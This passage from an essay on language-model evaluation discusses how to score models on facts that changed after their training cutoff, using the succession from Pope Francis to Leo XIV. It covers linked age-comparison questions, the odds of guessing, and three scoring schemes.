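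A model whose training data end in December 2024 might say that the pope is Francis, who died in April 2025 and was succeeded by Leo XIV the following month. A good linked question is whether the pope is older than King Charles III. Francis was born in 1936, Charles in 1948 and Leo in 1955, so the answer is yes for Francis and no for Leo. If the model says no, its answer would match an ordinary answer key but contradict its first answer.

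The examiner should first ask whether Francis was older than Charles, to check that the model can make the comparison. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, so each fact needs several questions. With five independent questions, the chance of guessing all of them correctly is about 3%.

The examiner should choose comparisons that writers seldom make. Thousands of articles call Francis the first Argentine pope, so a model could have learned to say where the pope comes from separately from answering other questions about him. Far fewer articles compare his age with the King's. Designers can draw other links from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's rules and reuse them for many facts, for example by asking about both an event and its opposite.

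A single combined score would be misleading, as it would be for the model trained on the false law of gravity. A model that agrees with itself on 95% of paraphrases and 55% of linked questions would average 75%, the same as a model that scores 75% on both.

### Three scores for a fact that has changed

A benchmark that includes changing facts must also choose a date for its answer key. Suppose an examiner in 2026 asks three models, all with a December 2024 cutoff, who the pope is, using five different wordings. Two of the models sometimes name Benedict XVI, who resigned in 2013.

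| Answers | Accuracy against today's facts | Accuracy as of the cutoff | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis five times | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Benedict XVI five times | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Francis three times, Benedict XVI twice | 0% | 60% | 40% |

Scoring against today's facts gives all three models zero. That is the right score for someone who wants to know who the pope is, and the right method for testing a finished product that can search the web. But it penalises the first model for the age of its training data and gives its answer the same score as one that was already 11 years out of date.

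Scoring as of the cutoff separates the first two models. The first learned from its data who was pope at the cutoff, and the second either did not learn this or learned it and still gave the older name. This scoring requires an answer key with dates, and developers' stated cutoffs are imprecise. A model may also have seen very little text about the last few months before its cutoff. The examiner should therefore leave out facts that changed shortly before or after that date. Removing questions that the training data could not have covered, as talkie's developers did, is simpler, but it shrinks the benchmark and does not correct the key for questions whose answers have changed.

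Models with different training cutoffs are also hard to compare, because each would need its own answer key. One solution is to put the date in the question and ask who was pope in December 2024. The right answer is then Francis for every model, and the key doesn't go out of date. But a model that answers the dated question correctly may still give an outdated name when there is no date, so a benchmark of what models treat as currently true must also include the undated question.

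Measuring agreement requires no answer key, but it cannot distinguish the first model from the second. As in the Hong Kong example, the first model's perfect agreement is also weak evidence that its answers come from one stored fact, and linked questions would provide better evidence. If the second model also judged the pope's age by Benedict's date of birth, both answers would seem to come from one outdated belief. To test this, the examiner would need to compare the pope with someone born between Benedict and Francis, such as Queen Elizabeth II's sister Margaret, who was born in 1930. A comparison with Charles would not work, because both popes were older than he is.
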